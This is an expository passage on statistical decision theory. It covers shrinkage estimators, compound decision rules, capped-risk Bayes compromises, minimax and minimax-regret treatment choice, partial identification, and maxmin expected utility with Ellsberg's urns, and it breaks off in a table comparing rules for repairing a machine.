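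They supported this with simulations but did not prove it, though simple algebra confirms it. When all three means are zero, the ordinary estimate's loss is S and the James–Stein rule's is S − 2 + 1/S, which is very large when S is near zero. The shrinkage factor 1 − 1/S is then a large negative number, which puts the estimate far from the origin on the opposite side. The probability of a loss above 20 is about 0.26% for the James–Stein rule and 0.017% for the ordinary estimate.

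An obvious repair is to set the shrinkage factor to zero whenever it is negative. Manski and Tetenov found no θ at which this *positive-part* rule failed to stochastically dominate the ordinary estimate, but they left open whether it dominates at every θ.

An older theorem appears to rule out stochastic dominance by the positive-part rule. Brown and Hwang (1989), in *Universal Domination and Stochastic Domination*, proved that for any number of means, when the ordinary estimates are uncorrelated and equally precise, no single rule improves on them under every loss that never decreases as the distance between estimate and truth grows. Stochastic dominance would require such an improvement, because one rule stochastically dominates another only if it does at least as well on average under every increasing function of the loss. So the positive-part rule must fail to dominate the ordinary estimates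 at some θ. The failure presumably involves rare, large losses, about which simulations give the least information.

This result depends on the equal precision. Brown and Hwang found that when the precisions differ, some rule beats the ordinary estimates under all these losses if there are enough means. In one special case, four means are enough.

This does not justify the ordinary estimate for someone who wants to minimise expected total squared error, but it does give some defence for using it to someone who mainly fears very large errors. Such people are among the most likely to use a worst-case criterion.

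### Guessing many signs

Sometimes a minimax rule is admissible and has no ties, but a rival with a slightly higher worst-case risk is much better elsewhere. In an example Herbert Robbins published in 1951, there are n unknown signs, each +1 or −1, and we observe each one with independent normal noise of variance 1. The loss is the share of signs we guess wrong.

The obvious rule guesses +1 when an observation is positive and −1 when it is negative. It errs when the noise exceeds 1 in the wrong direction, which has probability 0.159 whatever the signs are. It is also the Bayes rule if a fair coin decides each sign independently, so it is minimax, meaning that no rule can guarantee an expected error rate below 0.159.

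Suppose, however, that most of a thousand observations are positive. It would then be odd to keep treating the two signs as equally common. If we knew that a share q of the signs were +1, we could do better by guessing +1 whenever the observation exceeds ½ log((1 − q)/q), which is −0.55 for q = 3/4. We do not know q, but the average observation is close to 2q − 1, so we can estimate q by adding 1 to the average and halving the result. Robbins's rule uses this estimate in the threshold. The table gives the rule's approximate error rates when n is large.

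| Share of +1 signs | Obvious rule | Pooled rule | Pooled rule, on the −1 signs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.159 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| 0.6 | 0.159 | 0.154 | 0.213 |
| 0.75 | 0.159 | 0.127 | 0.326 |
| 0.9 | 0.159 | 0.070 | 0.539 |
| 0.99 | 0.159 | 0.010 | 0.903 |

Error in estimating q matters most when the signs are evenly split, where it adds roughly 0.36/n to the error rate. The worst case is therefore about 0.162 for 100 signs and 0.1590 for 1,000, compared with 0.1587 for the minimax rule. But the error rate is about 20% lower than the minimax rule's when three-quarters of the signs are the same, and more than 50% lower when nine-tenths are. Robbins called such rules asymptotically subminimax, meaning that their worst-case risk exceeds the minimax risk by an amount that vanishes as n grows, while their risk elsewhere is much lower.

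A result that Koenker and Gu call the fundamental theorem of compound decisions clarifies how pooling can help with separate problems. If we apply the same function to every observation, the average risk over the n problems equals the average risk in a single problem whose prior is the actual distribution of the n unknowns. This prior describes how common each value is, not anyone's opinion, and we can estimate it from the data. Robbins remarked that the observations could concern a butterfly in Ecuador and an oyster in Maryland. Koenker and Gu find this a little disingenuous, because the theory assumes that all the observations have the same form of noise and that only the average loss matters.

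Later work removed the restriction to normal noise and two signs. *Asymptotic Solutions of the Compound Decision Problem for Two Completely Specified Distributions* treats any two known distributions. For normal observations whose means may take many values, one can estimate the whole distribution of the means by maximum likelihood and use the resulting Bayes rule. Ritov (2023), in *No need for an oracle*, proves that this rule is asymptotically optimal even when the means are fixed rather than random.

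The pooled rule does much better over most values of q, but nearly all possible lists of signs are close to an even split. About 95% of the lists of 1,000 signs have between 469 and 531 plus signs, and for those the gain is negligible. So whether the pooled rule is better "in most cases" depends on how one counts cases, which is the sort of choice a prior would settle.

I think the last column of the table shows the more serious problem. If 90% of the signs are +1, the pooled rule misreads more than half of the −1 signs. If +1 stands for a healthy patient and −1 for a sick one, the rule would call most sick patients healthy, even though its overall error rate is low. As in the James–Stein hospital example, the remedy is to change the loss, here by penalizing a missed −1 more heavily.

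### Capping the worst case

Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, turned the search for such bargains into a criterion. Choose a prior G₀ as a guess based on past experience, and an amount t by which the worst-case risk may exceed the minimax risk V. Then solve

minimise r(G₀, δ) subject to sup over θ of R(θ, δ) ≤ V + t.

When t = 0, this picks the minimax rule with the lowest average risk, which is a sensible way to break ties. When t is large enough, the cap has no effect and the result is the Bayes rule.

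The rules (X + c)/(100 + 2c) illustrate the trade-off for the coin with 100 tosses and a uniform prior as the guess. The exact solution for a given cap may lie outside this family, but its average risk can only be lower. Risks are in ten-thousandths.

| Rule | Worst-case risk | Average risk, uniform prior | Risk at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (X + 5)/110 | 20.7 | 20.7 | 20.7 |
| (X + 4)/108 | 21.4 | 18.9 | 16.5 |
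| (X + 3)/106 | 22.2 | 17.5 | 13.1 |
| (X + 2)/104 | 23.1 | 16.6 | 10.7 |
| (X + 1)/102 | 24.0 | 16.3 | 9.3 |

Moving from the minimax rule to (X + 3)/106 raises the worst-case risk by 8%, but lowers the average risk by 15% and the risk at p = 0.1 by 36%. The last step in the table is a poor trade-off, since it raises the worst-case risk by 0.9 and lowers the average by only 0.3.

The cap matters much more when the Bayes rule's risk has no upper limit. If X is a single normal observation with variance 1, and we guess that its mean θ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the Bayes rule estimates θ as X/2. Its average risk is 0.5, half that of reporting X, but its risk at θ = 10 is above 25. A simple way to limit the worst-case risk is to halve X only when this moves it by no more than some k, and otherwise to move it towards zero by exactly k. Bradley Efron and Carl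 Morris called this a limited translation rule. Its risk never exceeds 1 + k². With k = 1/2, the worst-case risk is at most 1.25, or 25% above that of reporting X, and the average risk is 0.64, which achieves 72% of the Bayes rule's reduction in average risk. With k = 1, the average falls to 0.53, but the bound on the worst case rises to 2.

Koenker and Gu (2026), in *A Note on Robustifying Empirical Bayes*, compute the exact solution to Hodges and Lehmann's problem for normal data. They use an equivalence that Hodges and Lehmann proved. For a suitable ε between 0 and 1, the capped problem has the same solution as minimising

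(1 − ε)r(G₀, δ) + ε·sup over θ of R(θ, δ).

The second term is also ε times the highest average risk that any prior H can produce. The compromise is therefore a gamma-minimax rule, which minimises the worst average risk over a set of priors. Here the set contains every prior of the form (1 − ε)G₀ + εH, where 1 − ε is the weight we give our guess G₀ and H can be any prior. Finding the least favourable H is a convex problem that standard software can solve on a fine grid.

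It can be hard to tell in advance how much protection a given ε provides. In one of Koenker and Gu's examples, the prior is that θ is −2 or 2 with equal probability, and ε is 0.2. The pure Bayes rule has unbounded risk, while the compromise rule's worst-case risk is about 1.67, which is still two-thirds more than the risk of reporting X. Someone who expresses 20% doubt about a prior may not have meant to accept that increase. It seems better to cap the worst-case risk directly, in the units of the loss, and to try several caps before choosing one.

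Shortcuts to the compromise need the same checks as any other rule. Koenker and Gu extend one shortcut, limited translation, to other priors, and in most of their examples it stays close to the exact solution. But suppose we know that θ lies between −1 and 1, and our prior puts equal probability on the two endpoints. The Bayes rule tanh(X) is then minimax, so the cap on worst-case risk changes nothing. The shortcut still modifies the rule for large observations, and its risk is higher than that of tanh(X) at every θ in the interval.

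## Choosing between worst-case loss and worst-case regret

The comparisons so far have used expected loss. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage objected that minimizing the highest expected loss can make data worthless. He preferred to minimize the highest regret, which is the amount by which a rule's expected loss exceeds the lowest loss achievable if θ were known.

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, illustrates the objection with a ladder that may be defective. Replacing it costs 1 unit whether or not it is defective. Using it leads to an injury equivalent to a loss of 10 units if it is defective, and a gain of 1 unit if it is sound. The worst-case loss is 1 for replacing the ladder and 10 for using it, so the criterion favours replacing it.

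Now suppose a free test of the ladder is right 99% of the time. If we follow the test and the ladder is defective, our expected loss is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09, which is more than the loss of 1 from throwing the ladder away. Under the criterion, we should therefore throw it away whatever the test shows. The same is true for any test that sometimes passes a defective ladder.

### A trial that cannot change the decision

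The practical choice between an old treatment and a new one has the same structure as the ladder example. An earlier section gave an example in which the new treatment had only two possible success rates, and the general argument is nearly as short.

Suppose that the old treatment succeeds with a known probability μ₀, strictly between 0 and 1, and the new one with an unknown probability μ, which could be anything from 0 to 1. In a trial of the new treatment, X of n patients recover. A rule δ(X) gives the fraction of future patients who will receive the new treatment. Their expected success rate is

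μ₀ + (μ − μ₀)E_μ[δ(X)].

If we never adopt the new treatment, the success rate equals μ₀ for every μ. Any other rule has δ(x) > 0 for at least one trial result x. When μ lies between 0 and μ₀, that result has a positive probability, so E_μ[δ(X)] is positive and the success rate is below μ₀. Never adopting is therefore the only maximin rule, even if the old treatment cures 1% of patients and the new one cured all thousand patients in the trial.

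Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove a version in which the welfare from the old policy may also be unknown. Keeping the old policy is maximin if its lowest possible welfare is the same across all states as across only those in which the new policy is no better. If both treatments could be arbitrarily bad, the criterion typically cannot distinguish between rules. For instance, when both might fail every patient, every rule has a worst-case success rate of zero, including the rule that picks whichever treatment did worse in the trial.

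### What regret subtracts

The regret of a rule δ at θ is

R(θ, δ) − min over a of L(θ, a).

In the ladder example, the lowest possible loss is 1 if the ladder is defective and −1 if it is sound. Always buying a new ladder has a regret of 0 in the first case and 2 in the second. Following the 99% test has regrets of 0.09 and 0.02, so using the test is better by the worst-case regret criterion.

With two treatments, regret has a simple form. A correct choice has no regret, and a wrong one costs the difference between the two success rates, so

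regret = probability of choosing the worse treatment × |μ − μ₀|.

In the earlier example, the trial-based rule errs 5% of the time. Its regret is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 if the new treatment is worse (30% against 50%) and 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 if it is better (80% against 50%). Never adopting the new treatment has a regret of 0.3 in the second case. The trial is valuable under worst-case regret because cures lost by rejecting a better treatment count as much as the same number lost by adopting a worse one. Opocher suggests interpreting worst-case regret as the most a policymaker would expect to pay if they had to compensate people for every wrong decision.

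The amount subtracted to get regret depends on θ but not on the rule, so it doesn't change the ranking of rules at each θ or the set of admissible rules. It also lowers every rule's average risk under a given prior by the same number, so a Bayesian ranks the rules the same way using loss or regret. The choice between them matters only when we compare risks at different values of θ, as we must to find a rule's worst case.

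The two criteria agree whenever the best attainable loss is the same at every θ, because regret then differs from loss only by a constant. In ordinary point estimation, as in the coin problem, that constant is zero, so the earlier results on coins and normal means also hold for regret. Savage recalls that Wald always stated the criterion in terms of loss but regarded problems with a best loss of zero as typical. Savage had thought the idea of regret was Wald's until Wald disowned it.

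A small change to the coin problem separates the two criteria. In an example of Hodges and Lehmann's that Savage discusses, we see n tosses and then have to predict the next one. We name a number a and pay (1 − a)² if the next toss is heads and a² if it is tails. The expected payment is

(a − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term is the expected loss due to the coin's randomness, which we would incur even if we knew p. Always naming 1/2 gives an expected loss of 1/4 for every p. Any other rule has a higher expected loss when p = 1/2, so the only minimax rule for loss is to name 1/2 and ignore the tosses. Regret removes the second term and leaves squared error, for which the minimax rule is (X + √n/2)/(n + √n).

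### Acting on a normal estimate

Many studies report an estimated effect and a standard error. Let Δ be the effect of a new policy on welfare, net of its costs, and let X be a normal estimate of Δ with standard error σ. The obvious rule is to adopt the policy if X is positive. When Δ is positive, this rule errs with probability Φ(−Δ/σ), so its regret is

ΔΦ(−Δ/σ).

The regret is small when the effect is small, because a mistake does little harm, and when the effect is large, because a mistake is unlikely. It peaks at about 0.17σ when Δ ≈ 0.75σ, where the probability of a mistake is 23%. By symmetry, the regret is the same at −Δ.

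No rule has a lower worst-case regret. Suppose Nature chooses Δ = 0.75σ or Δ = −0.75σ with probability 1/2 each. The Bayes rule for this prior is to adopt if X is positive, and its regret is highest at exactly these two points. This rule is therefore minimax by the test from the game against Nature, and it is the only minimax rule because the prior has only one Bayes rule.

The table compares this rule with a conventional one-sided test at the 5% level and with the rule that minimises worst-case loss.

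| Rule | Worst regret if the policy is good | Worst regret if the policy is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt if X > 0 | 0.17σ | 0.17σ |
| Adopt if X > 1.645σ | 0.84σ | 0.008σ |
| Never adopt | No limit | 0 |

The test's worst-case regret is about five times that of the simple rule. The test would be the minimax-regret rule only if a unit of harm from a bad policy counted about a hundred times as much as a unit of forgone benefit. Giving harm more weight may be right for a drug that could kill, but a hundred to one is extreme, and few people who use the 5% level have chosen that ratio deliberately.

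Manski describes a comparison of two rules for choosing a treatment after a trial with 145 patients on each of two treatments and a success-or-failure outcome. Worst-case regret was 0.01 for the empirical success rule, which picks the treatment with the higher success rate in the trial, and 0.05 for the usual 5% test. This agrees with the table, since σ is at most about 0.059 in such a trial. In more recent work, Manski recommends using maximum regret instead of the power of a test to measure how informative a clinical trial is. By the same calculation, a planner who will accept an expected loss of one success per hundred patients would need 145 patients per treatment.

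Minimax regret can also guide the decision to collect more data. In *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*, Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026) add the option of postponing the decision and running a second study at a known cost. The minimax-regret rule adopts the policy if the first estimate is high enough, rejects it if the estimate is low enough, and runs the second study in between. They define the A-value as the cost at which the second study stops being worthwhile. For a given p-value, the A-value is higher when the standard error is larger, because larger mistakes are then hard to rule out.

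They applied this to 42 evaluations of cash-transfer programmes, assuming a $10 million rollout and a second study as precise as the first. The median A-value was about $3,500 and the mean about $310,000. A follow-up costing $500,000 would have been worthwhile for three of the programmes. Under worst-case loss, the value of a follow-up would be zero for every programme, because never adopting the programme already guarantees no loss relative to the status quo.

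### Exact rules and the limits of the repair

Opocher traces the current literature on treatment choice to a 2004 article in which Manski applied worst-case regret to the problem. Stoye's *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples* (2009) then derived exact rules without normal approximations. Empirical success rules often come close to these exact rules, but can differ a good deal in small samples and under some designs.

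One of Stoye's results covers trials in which a fair coin assigns each patient to one of two treatments. For success-or-failure outcomes, the exact rule subtracts each treatment's failures from its successes and picks the treatment with the higher total. If the groups are the same size, this is the treatment with the higher success rate. If they differ in size, the rule can pick the treatment with the lower success rate, a problem discussed in a later section. As in the normal case, the hardest states for this rule have treatment effects of intermediate size. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) proves that every least favourable prior puts all its weight on states in which the two success rates differ by a single amount, which depends on the size of the trial.

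Switching from worst-case loss to worst-case regret does not always make the data useful. Parmigiani (1992), in *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism*, constructed an example in which Savage's objection applies to worst-case regret but not to worst-case loss. The objection can also apply to worst-case regret in ordinary trials when the goal is something other than the mean outcome. Guggenberger, Mehta and Pavlov (2023), in *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples*, study a decision maker who cares about a quantile of patients' outcomes, such as the median, with outcomes between 0 and 1. When a trial gives each treatment to a fixed number of patients, every rule has a worst-case regret of 1, so every rule minimizes worst-case regret, including rules that ignore the data.

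To see why, suppose a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. A treatment's median outcome is 1 if it succeeds more than half the time and 0 if less than half. The two treatments' success rates can lie on either side of 1/2, so close together that the trial hardly distinguishes them. Any rule will then sometimes pick the worse treatment, and for some such pair of rates its overall success rate will be just under 1/2. The rule's median outcome is then 0, although the better treatment's is 1. When the old treatment's quantile is known and above 1/2, the only minimax-regret rule is never to adopt the new treatment.

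Manski and Tetenov's quantiles, by contrast, were taken across possible trials, and the success rate itself was still a mean over patients.

Evaluating a rule by its mean regret over trials is a further choice. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) instead averages the square of regret, which penalises large mistakes more heavily. Suppose one treatment is better by Δ and we can't tell which. If we give each treatment to half the population, regret is always Δ/2. If we toss a coin to choose one treatment for everybody, regret is either 0 or Δ. The mean regret is the same, but the mean squared regret is Δ²/4 for the split and Δ²/2 for the coin toss. The optimal rules under squared regret therefore split the population, in a proportion that depends on the estimated effect divided by its standard error.

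In the standard problem, where the mean outcome matters and the trial eventually reveals which treatment is better, the case for using worst-case regret rather than worst-case loss seems strong. Montiel Olea and colleagues similarly conclude from the accumulated results that, for state spaces that describe real decisions, ignored data is a more serious problem for maximin than for minimax regret.

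### When no amount of data settles the sign

A larger trial reduces sampling error, but it cannot correct for having studied the wrong population. An effect is *partially identified* when even unlimited data would only narrow it to a range. Stoye (2012), in *New Perspectives on Statistical Decisions Under Ambiguity*, describes this as ambiguity that does not vanish as the sample grows.

Suppose a trial estimates the effect μ of a policy in one region, and the effect μ* in the region where we would use the policy may differ from μ by up to a known amount k. The estimate X is normal with mean μ and standard error σ. If μ is between −k and k, we would not know the sign of μ* even if we knew μ exactly.

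This keeps worst-case regret at or above k/2, whatever the sample size. Let μ be 0 and let μ* be k or −k with equal probability. The data have the same distribution either way, so every rule has an average regret of k/2, and its worst-case regret is at least as large as that average.

Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification*, give a complete solution to this problem. If k is at most σ√(π/2), or about 1.25σ, it is still minimax to adopt whenever X is positive, as if k were zero. We can find this limit by considering the rule's regret when μ* = μ + k, which is

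(μ + k)Φ(−μ/σ).

At μ = 0 this regret is k/2 and its slope is 1/2 − k/(σ√(2π)), which is negative when k exceeds σ√(π/2). The regret then rises above k/2 when the trial effect is slightly negative and the effect in the target region is still positive. The trial problem in the section on computation, with k = 3 and σ = 1, is an example.

To get down to k/2, a rule has to respond to the estimate more gradually. One solution adopts with probability 0 below −k*, with probability 1 above k*, and with a probability that rises in a straight line in between. The number k* is slightly less than k when k is large relative to σ, and is the positive solution of

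k*/(2k) − 1/2 + Φ(−k*/σ) = 0.

Another minimax rule adopts with probability Φ(X/√(2k²/π − σ²)), which never reaches 0 or 1. Any weighted average of the two rules is also minimax, so there are infinitely many. The table shows the probability of adoption for k = 3 and σ = 1.

| Estimate X | Straight-line rule | Smooth rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
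| 4 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Montiel Olea and colleagues extend the analysis to decisions based on many estimates, such as using trials in several countries to choose a policy for another. They find that each of the three usual criteria gives less guidance than one would hope.

Dominance does not rule out any decision rule, because every rule is admissible, even one that adopts the policy only when the estimates are very bad. Suppose that a rule d′ dominated another rule d, and consider values of μ at which μ* could have either sign. On average, d′ must adopt at least as often as d in case μ* is positive, and at most as often in case it is negative, so the two rules have the same average adoption at every such μ. With normal data, two rules whose averages agree over an open set of means are the same except on data sets with total probability zero, so d′ cannot dominate d.

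This proof requires an open set of means at which the sign is in doubt, and data with bounded completeness, the property used in the last step. The theorem can fail when errors are bounded. If the error in X is uniform between −1 and 1 and k = 1, μ* must be positive when the estimate is above 2 and negative when it is below −2. A rule that adopts in the first case, declines in the second and otherwise tosses a coin dominates always tossing a coin. Even with normal data, the theorem does not imply that all rules are equally sensible, because admissibility is a weak test.

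Maximin again leads to ignoring the data and keeping the status quo under the condition given earlier. This result does not require partial identification or normally distributed data.

The result about infinitely many minimax-regret rules has the most demanding assumptions. The data are normal with known variances, and the policy's effect and the means of the data are linear in θ. The parameter space is convex and contains −θ for every θ in it. The range of possible effects must also be wide relative to the sampling error, as in the condition k > σ√(π/2). The claim that all of these rules sometimes randomise applies only to rules that depend on one particular weighted sum of the estimates and never adopt the policy less often as that sum rises. Without the last restriction, a rule could avoid an explicit lottery by using, say, the distant decimal places of an estimate as random numbers,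 though such a rule would be hard to defend in public.

Stoye (2007), in *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Finite Samples and Missing Outcome Data*, had already found that a lottery between two rules achieves minimax regret when some patients' outcomes are missing.

Because many rules tie, Montiel Olea and colleagues propose choosing the one that randomises least, arguing that policymakers may find it hard to expose only part of a population to a policy. Among rules that rise with the estimate in a symmetric S-shape or a straight line, the straight-line rule randomises least. It never randomises when the interval from X − k to X + k excludes zero, whereas the smooth rule always randomises.

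They also compare the tied rules by their worst-case regret at each fixed value of μ, which they call profiled regret. For parameter values based on a real application, the straight-line rule does better than the smooth one almost everywhere, and its advantage grows rapidly for large effects. But for some other parameter values, it does slightly worse when μ is close to zero.

Qiu and Stoye show what the rule would recommend for a Colombian programme that subsidises university students above a threshold of ability. The question is whether to raise the threshold, which would save about $12,000 per student excluded but forgo a benefit of about $60,000 for each who then did not attend. The data reveal the subsidy's effect only for students at the existing boundary, so k depends on how quickly we think the effect could change with ability. For an increase of 38 points, the estimated gain is −$6,359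 per student, with a standard error of about $1,100. The rule gives these probabilities of raising the threshold:

| Largest possible difference, k | Probability of raising the threshold |
|---|---|
| $4,079 | 0 |
| $8,158 | 0.11 |
| $12,237 | 0.24 |

The recommendation thus depends heavily on k, which cannot be determined from the data, and Qiu and Stoye concede that their range for it is ad hoc. A policymaker may also object to a 24% chance of making a change that, by the best estimate, would lose money.

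Large-sample theory has only recently begun to cover such problems. If k stays fixed as the sample grows, sampling error drops out of the comparison and too many rules look optimal. In *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026) let k shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so that sampling error and k both still matter in the limit. This justifies using the normal solution above as an approximation when the data are not normal. If the sample is so large that only k matters, they recommend the simpler approach of treating the estimate as exact.

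Savage defended worst-case regret by arguing that people might accept the criterion when the worst-case regret was small, and he expected cheap observations to make it small in many problems. This defence is weakest under partial identification, because observations cannot bring the worst-case regret below k/2.

### Adding an option can reverse a ranking

We measure regret against the best available option, so an option's regret depends on what else is available. Suppose a farmer is choosing between wheat and barley, and may add sorghum as a third option. The table gives profits in thousands of dollars.

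| | Wheat | Barley | Sorghum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet year | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Dry year | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Worst regret, wheat and barley only | 3 | 4 | – |
| Worst regret, all three | 6 | 4 | 10 |

With only wheat and barley available, wheat's worst regret is 5 − 2 = 3, in a dry year, and barley's is 10 − 6 = 4, in a wet year, so the farmer plants wheat. Adding sorghum raises the best possible profit in a dry year from 5 to 8. Wheat's worst regret rises to 6. Barley's regret in a dry year rises from 0 to 3, but its worst regret is still 4, in a wet year. The farmer now plants barley, although the profits from wheat and barley have not changed and sorghum is the worst of the three.

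Dividing the land between crops makes the reversal smaller but does not remove it. With only wheat and barley available, the minimax-regret plan puts 57% of the land under wheat. When sorghum is added, the plan puts 14% under wheat, the rest under barley and none under sorghum. Maximising worst-case profit favours barley whether or not sorghum is available.

The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954, arguing that an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the others. Savage agreed that the behaviour would be absurd in someone who claimed to be choosing the best option, and compared it to switching an order from chicken to duck because the butcher also has geese. But he denied that anyone claimed the criterion picked the best option, and regarded it as a rule of thumb for cases in which probabilities are too vague to use. He argued that ranking options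 consistently while respecting dominance and related principles would practically amount to having personal probabilities. He also thought the reversal was natural in a group whose members disagree. For example, a banquet committee about to settle on chicken might compromise on duck after learning that goose was available.

Two later replies, both of which Manski reports, question the principle itself, known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1993 that we cannot judge a criterion by such axioms without considering the context of the decision. Manski argued in 2011 that violating the axiom matters only if it lowers welfare. He noted that a unique minimax-regret choice is never dominated, so the farmer who switches to barley has not picked a crop that does worse than another crop in every kind of year.

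Manski's reply works for a farmer with a fixed list of crops, but it does not address who writes the list. A seed merchant who wanted to sell barley could lead the farmer to choose it by adding sorghum to the list, and an official could steer a policy choice by adding a proposal that nobody intends to carry out. The best safeguard is probably to measure regret only against options that are actually available, and to check whether the choice changes when we drop those nobody would choose.

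## How worst-case risk relates to maxmin choice under ambiguity

Neither Wald's criterion nor Savage's regret version of it uses a prior for θ. Economists later arrived at a similar criterion by studying how people choose when they cannot put a probability on an event. Their model, maxmin expected utility, ranks options by their lowest expected utility over a set of priors. Ranking by worst-case risk is the special case in which the set contains every prior for θ.

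### Ellsberg's urns

Savage's axioms for rational choice imply that anyone who follows them acts as if every event had a probability. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the economist Daniel Ellsberg described bets for which many sensible people do not act this way.

An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball at random. The table gives the prize and the chance of winning for each of four bets. For two of the bets, that chance depends on how many balls are black.

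| Bet on | Red drawn | Black drawn | Yellow drawn | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 | 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | 1/3 to 1 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

People most often prefer red to black, and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". No probabilities fit both choices, because the first requires red to be more likely than black and the second requires the opposite, since yellow wins in both of the last two bets. The choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle, under which the ranking of two options should not depend on what they pay in events where they pay the same.

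Ellsberg's evidence came from informal questioning, not a controlled experiment. Some people, including the economist Paul Samuelson, followed the axioms. Others violated them and wanted to keep their choices even after seeing the conflict, and Savage was among them when Ellsberg last asked him.

Ellsberg attributed the pattern to *ambiguity*, a feature of our information about likelihoods that depends on how much we have, how reliable it is and how consistent it is. Here we use the word to mean uncertainty for which the decision maker has no single probability distribution.

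If we treat the colour of the ball as the unknown state, worst-case reasoning cannot explain the choices. Every bet can lose, so all four have a worst payoff of zero, and the worst regrets within each pair are also equal. But if we treat the number of black balls as the parameter θ and the draw as random given θ, the worst-case criterion favours the popular choice in each pair. Red guarantees a 1/3 chance of winning, while black guarantees no chance, and "black or yellow" guarantees 2/3, while "red or yellow" guarantees only 1/3. Furtado (2022) models a version of the urn this way in *The Behavioral Implications of Statistical Decision Theory*.

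Worst-case regret still gives a tie. If we bet on red, we give up a 1/3 chance of winning if all 60 balls are black, and if we bet on black, we give up the same chance if none are. The other pair ties for the same reason. Regret worked better than loss in the treatment problems of the last section, but it does not explain aversion to ambiguity here.

### The Gilboa–Schmeidler axioms

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) found axioms that allow Ellsberg's choices and still lead to a definite formula. In their framework, an *act* assigns a lottery over prizes to each state of the world. To mix two acts, we toss a coin of known bias in each state to determine which act's lottery we get.

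Several of the axioms are standard. The person can rank all acts consistently, and small changes in an act do not cause jumps in its ranking. An act that is at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall. The person prefers at least one act to another.

The usual independence axiom requires that if we prefer f to g, we also prefer a mixture of f and h to the same mixture of g and h, whatever h is. Ellsberg's choices violate this. Suppose a fair coin decides whether we get our chosen bet or a bet on yellow. Our overall chance of winning is then between 1/6 and 1/2 if we chose red, and exactly 1/3 if we chose black. The bet on yellow offsets the ambiguity of the bet on black, so someone who dislikes ambiguity may prefer red on its own but black in the mixture.

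*Certainty independence* requires the axiom to hold only when h gives the same lottery in every state. Suppose the coin decides whether we get our bet or a ticket with a known 50% chance of $100. Our chance of winning is then 5/12 if we bet on red, and between 1/4 and 7/12 if we bet on black. The ticket is worth the same whatever the urn contains, so it cannot offset any ambiguity and should not change the ranking.

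*Uncertainty aversion* says that if we are indifferent between two acts, any mixture of them is at least as good as either. Most people would be indifferent between betting on black and betting on yellow, and either bet may have no chance of winning. Letting a fair coin choose between them gives a 1/3 chance of winning whatever the urn contains.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a preference satisfies the axioms if and only if there is a utility function u and a closed, convex set C of probability distributions over states such that f is at least as good as g exactly when

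min over P in C of E_P u(f) ≥ min over P in C of E_P u(g).

The set C is unique, and u is unique up to its unit and zero point. If we restore the full independence axiom, C contains only one distribution and the person maximises ordinary expected utility.

The proof assigns each act a value, which is the utility of the constant act that is equally good. Certainty independence implies that rescaling an act's utilities or adding a constant to them changes its value in the same way. Together with uncertainty aversion, this makes the value a concave function of the utilities. A concave function is the lower envelope of the linear functions that lie above it, and monotonicity ensures that each linear function needed here is an expectation under some probability distribution. The value is therefore a minimum of expectations.

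C need not describe what the person believes. If someone finds the bet on black exactly as good as a known 1/4 chance of $100, the lowest probability of black in C is 1/4. This person may be sure that at least 23 balls are black, or may think any number is possible and be only moderately cautious.

### Worst-case risk as a minimum over priors

Chamberlain (2000), in *Econometric Applications of Maxmin Expected Utility*, translates this model into statistical decision theory. A state is a pair (θ, x) of a parameter and a data set. A decision rule δ is an act, and its utility in state (θ, x) is −L(θ, δ(x)). Drawing θ from a prior π and then x from P_θ, the distribution of the data given θ, gives a distribution Q_π over states. The expected utility of δ under Q_π is therefore minus its average risk, −r(π, δ).

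Now let C contain Q_π for every possible π. As in the game against Nature, no average risk can exceed the worst-case risk, and a prior with all its weight on one θ gives exactly R(θ, δ). Hence

inf over π of E_{Q_π}[−L(θ, δ(x))] = −sup over θ of R(θ, δ).

The identity holds for every rule, so maxmin expected utility and worst-case risk rank all rules the same way, not just the best one.

This set of distributions is convex, because a mixture of two priors is also a prior. It may not be closed if the parameter space is infinite, but taking its closure does not change the infimum when losses are bounded. The Gilboa–Schmeidler theorem covers only acts with bounded utility, so it does not apply to squared error for an unrestricted normal mean, although the identity still holds there.

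If π ranges only over a smaller set Γ, we get the gamma-minimax criterion, which we used earlier to guard against a wrong prior. It minimises

sup over π in Γ of r(π, δ).

Chamberlain connects the criterion to I. J. Good's 1952 argument that a minimax solution is reasonable provided we admit only reasonable priors. If the set of priors Γ contains a single prior, the solution is the Bayes rule for that prior.

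The game against Nature works as before, except that Nature may now use only priors in Γ and mixtures of them. If Γ consists of finitely many priors and their mixtures, finding the least favourable prior means maximising a concave function.

### One problem with three sets of priors

Suppose a machine is either worn or sound, and we must decide whether to repair it. The loss is 4 if we repair a sound machine, 10 if we run a worn one, and 0 if we decide correctly. A test triggers an alarm with probability 0.8 if the machine is worn and 0.3 if it is sound. If we repair the machine only when the alarm goes off, our risk is 0.2 × 10 = 2 if it is worn and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 if it is sound.

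Let q be the prior probability that the machine is worn. The table compares three simple rules with a lottery that follows the alarm with probability 5/6 and otherwise repairs the machine whatever the test shows.

| Rule | Risk if worn | Risk if sound | Worst-case risk | Highest average risk, q from 0.1 to 0.3 | Average risk, q = 0.1 |
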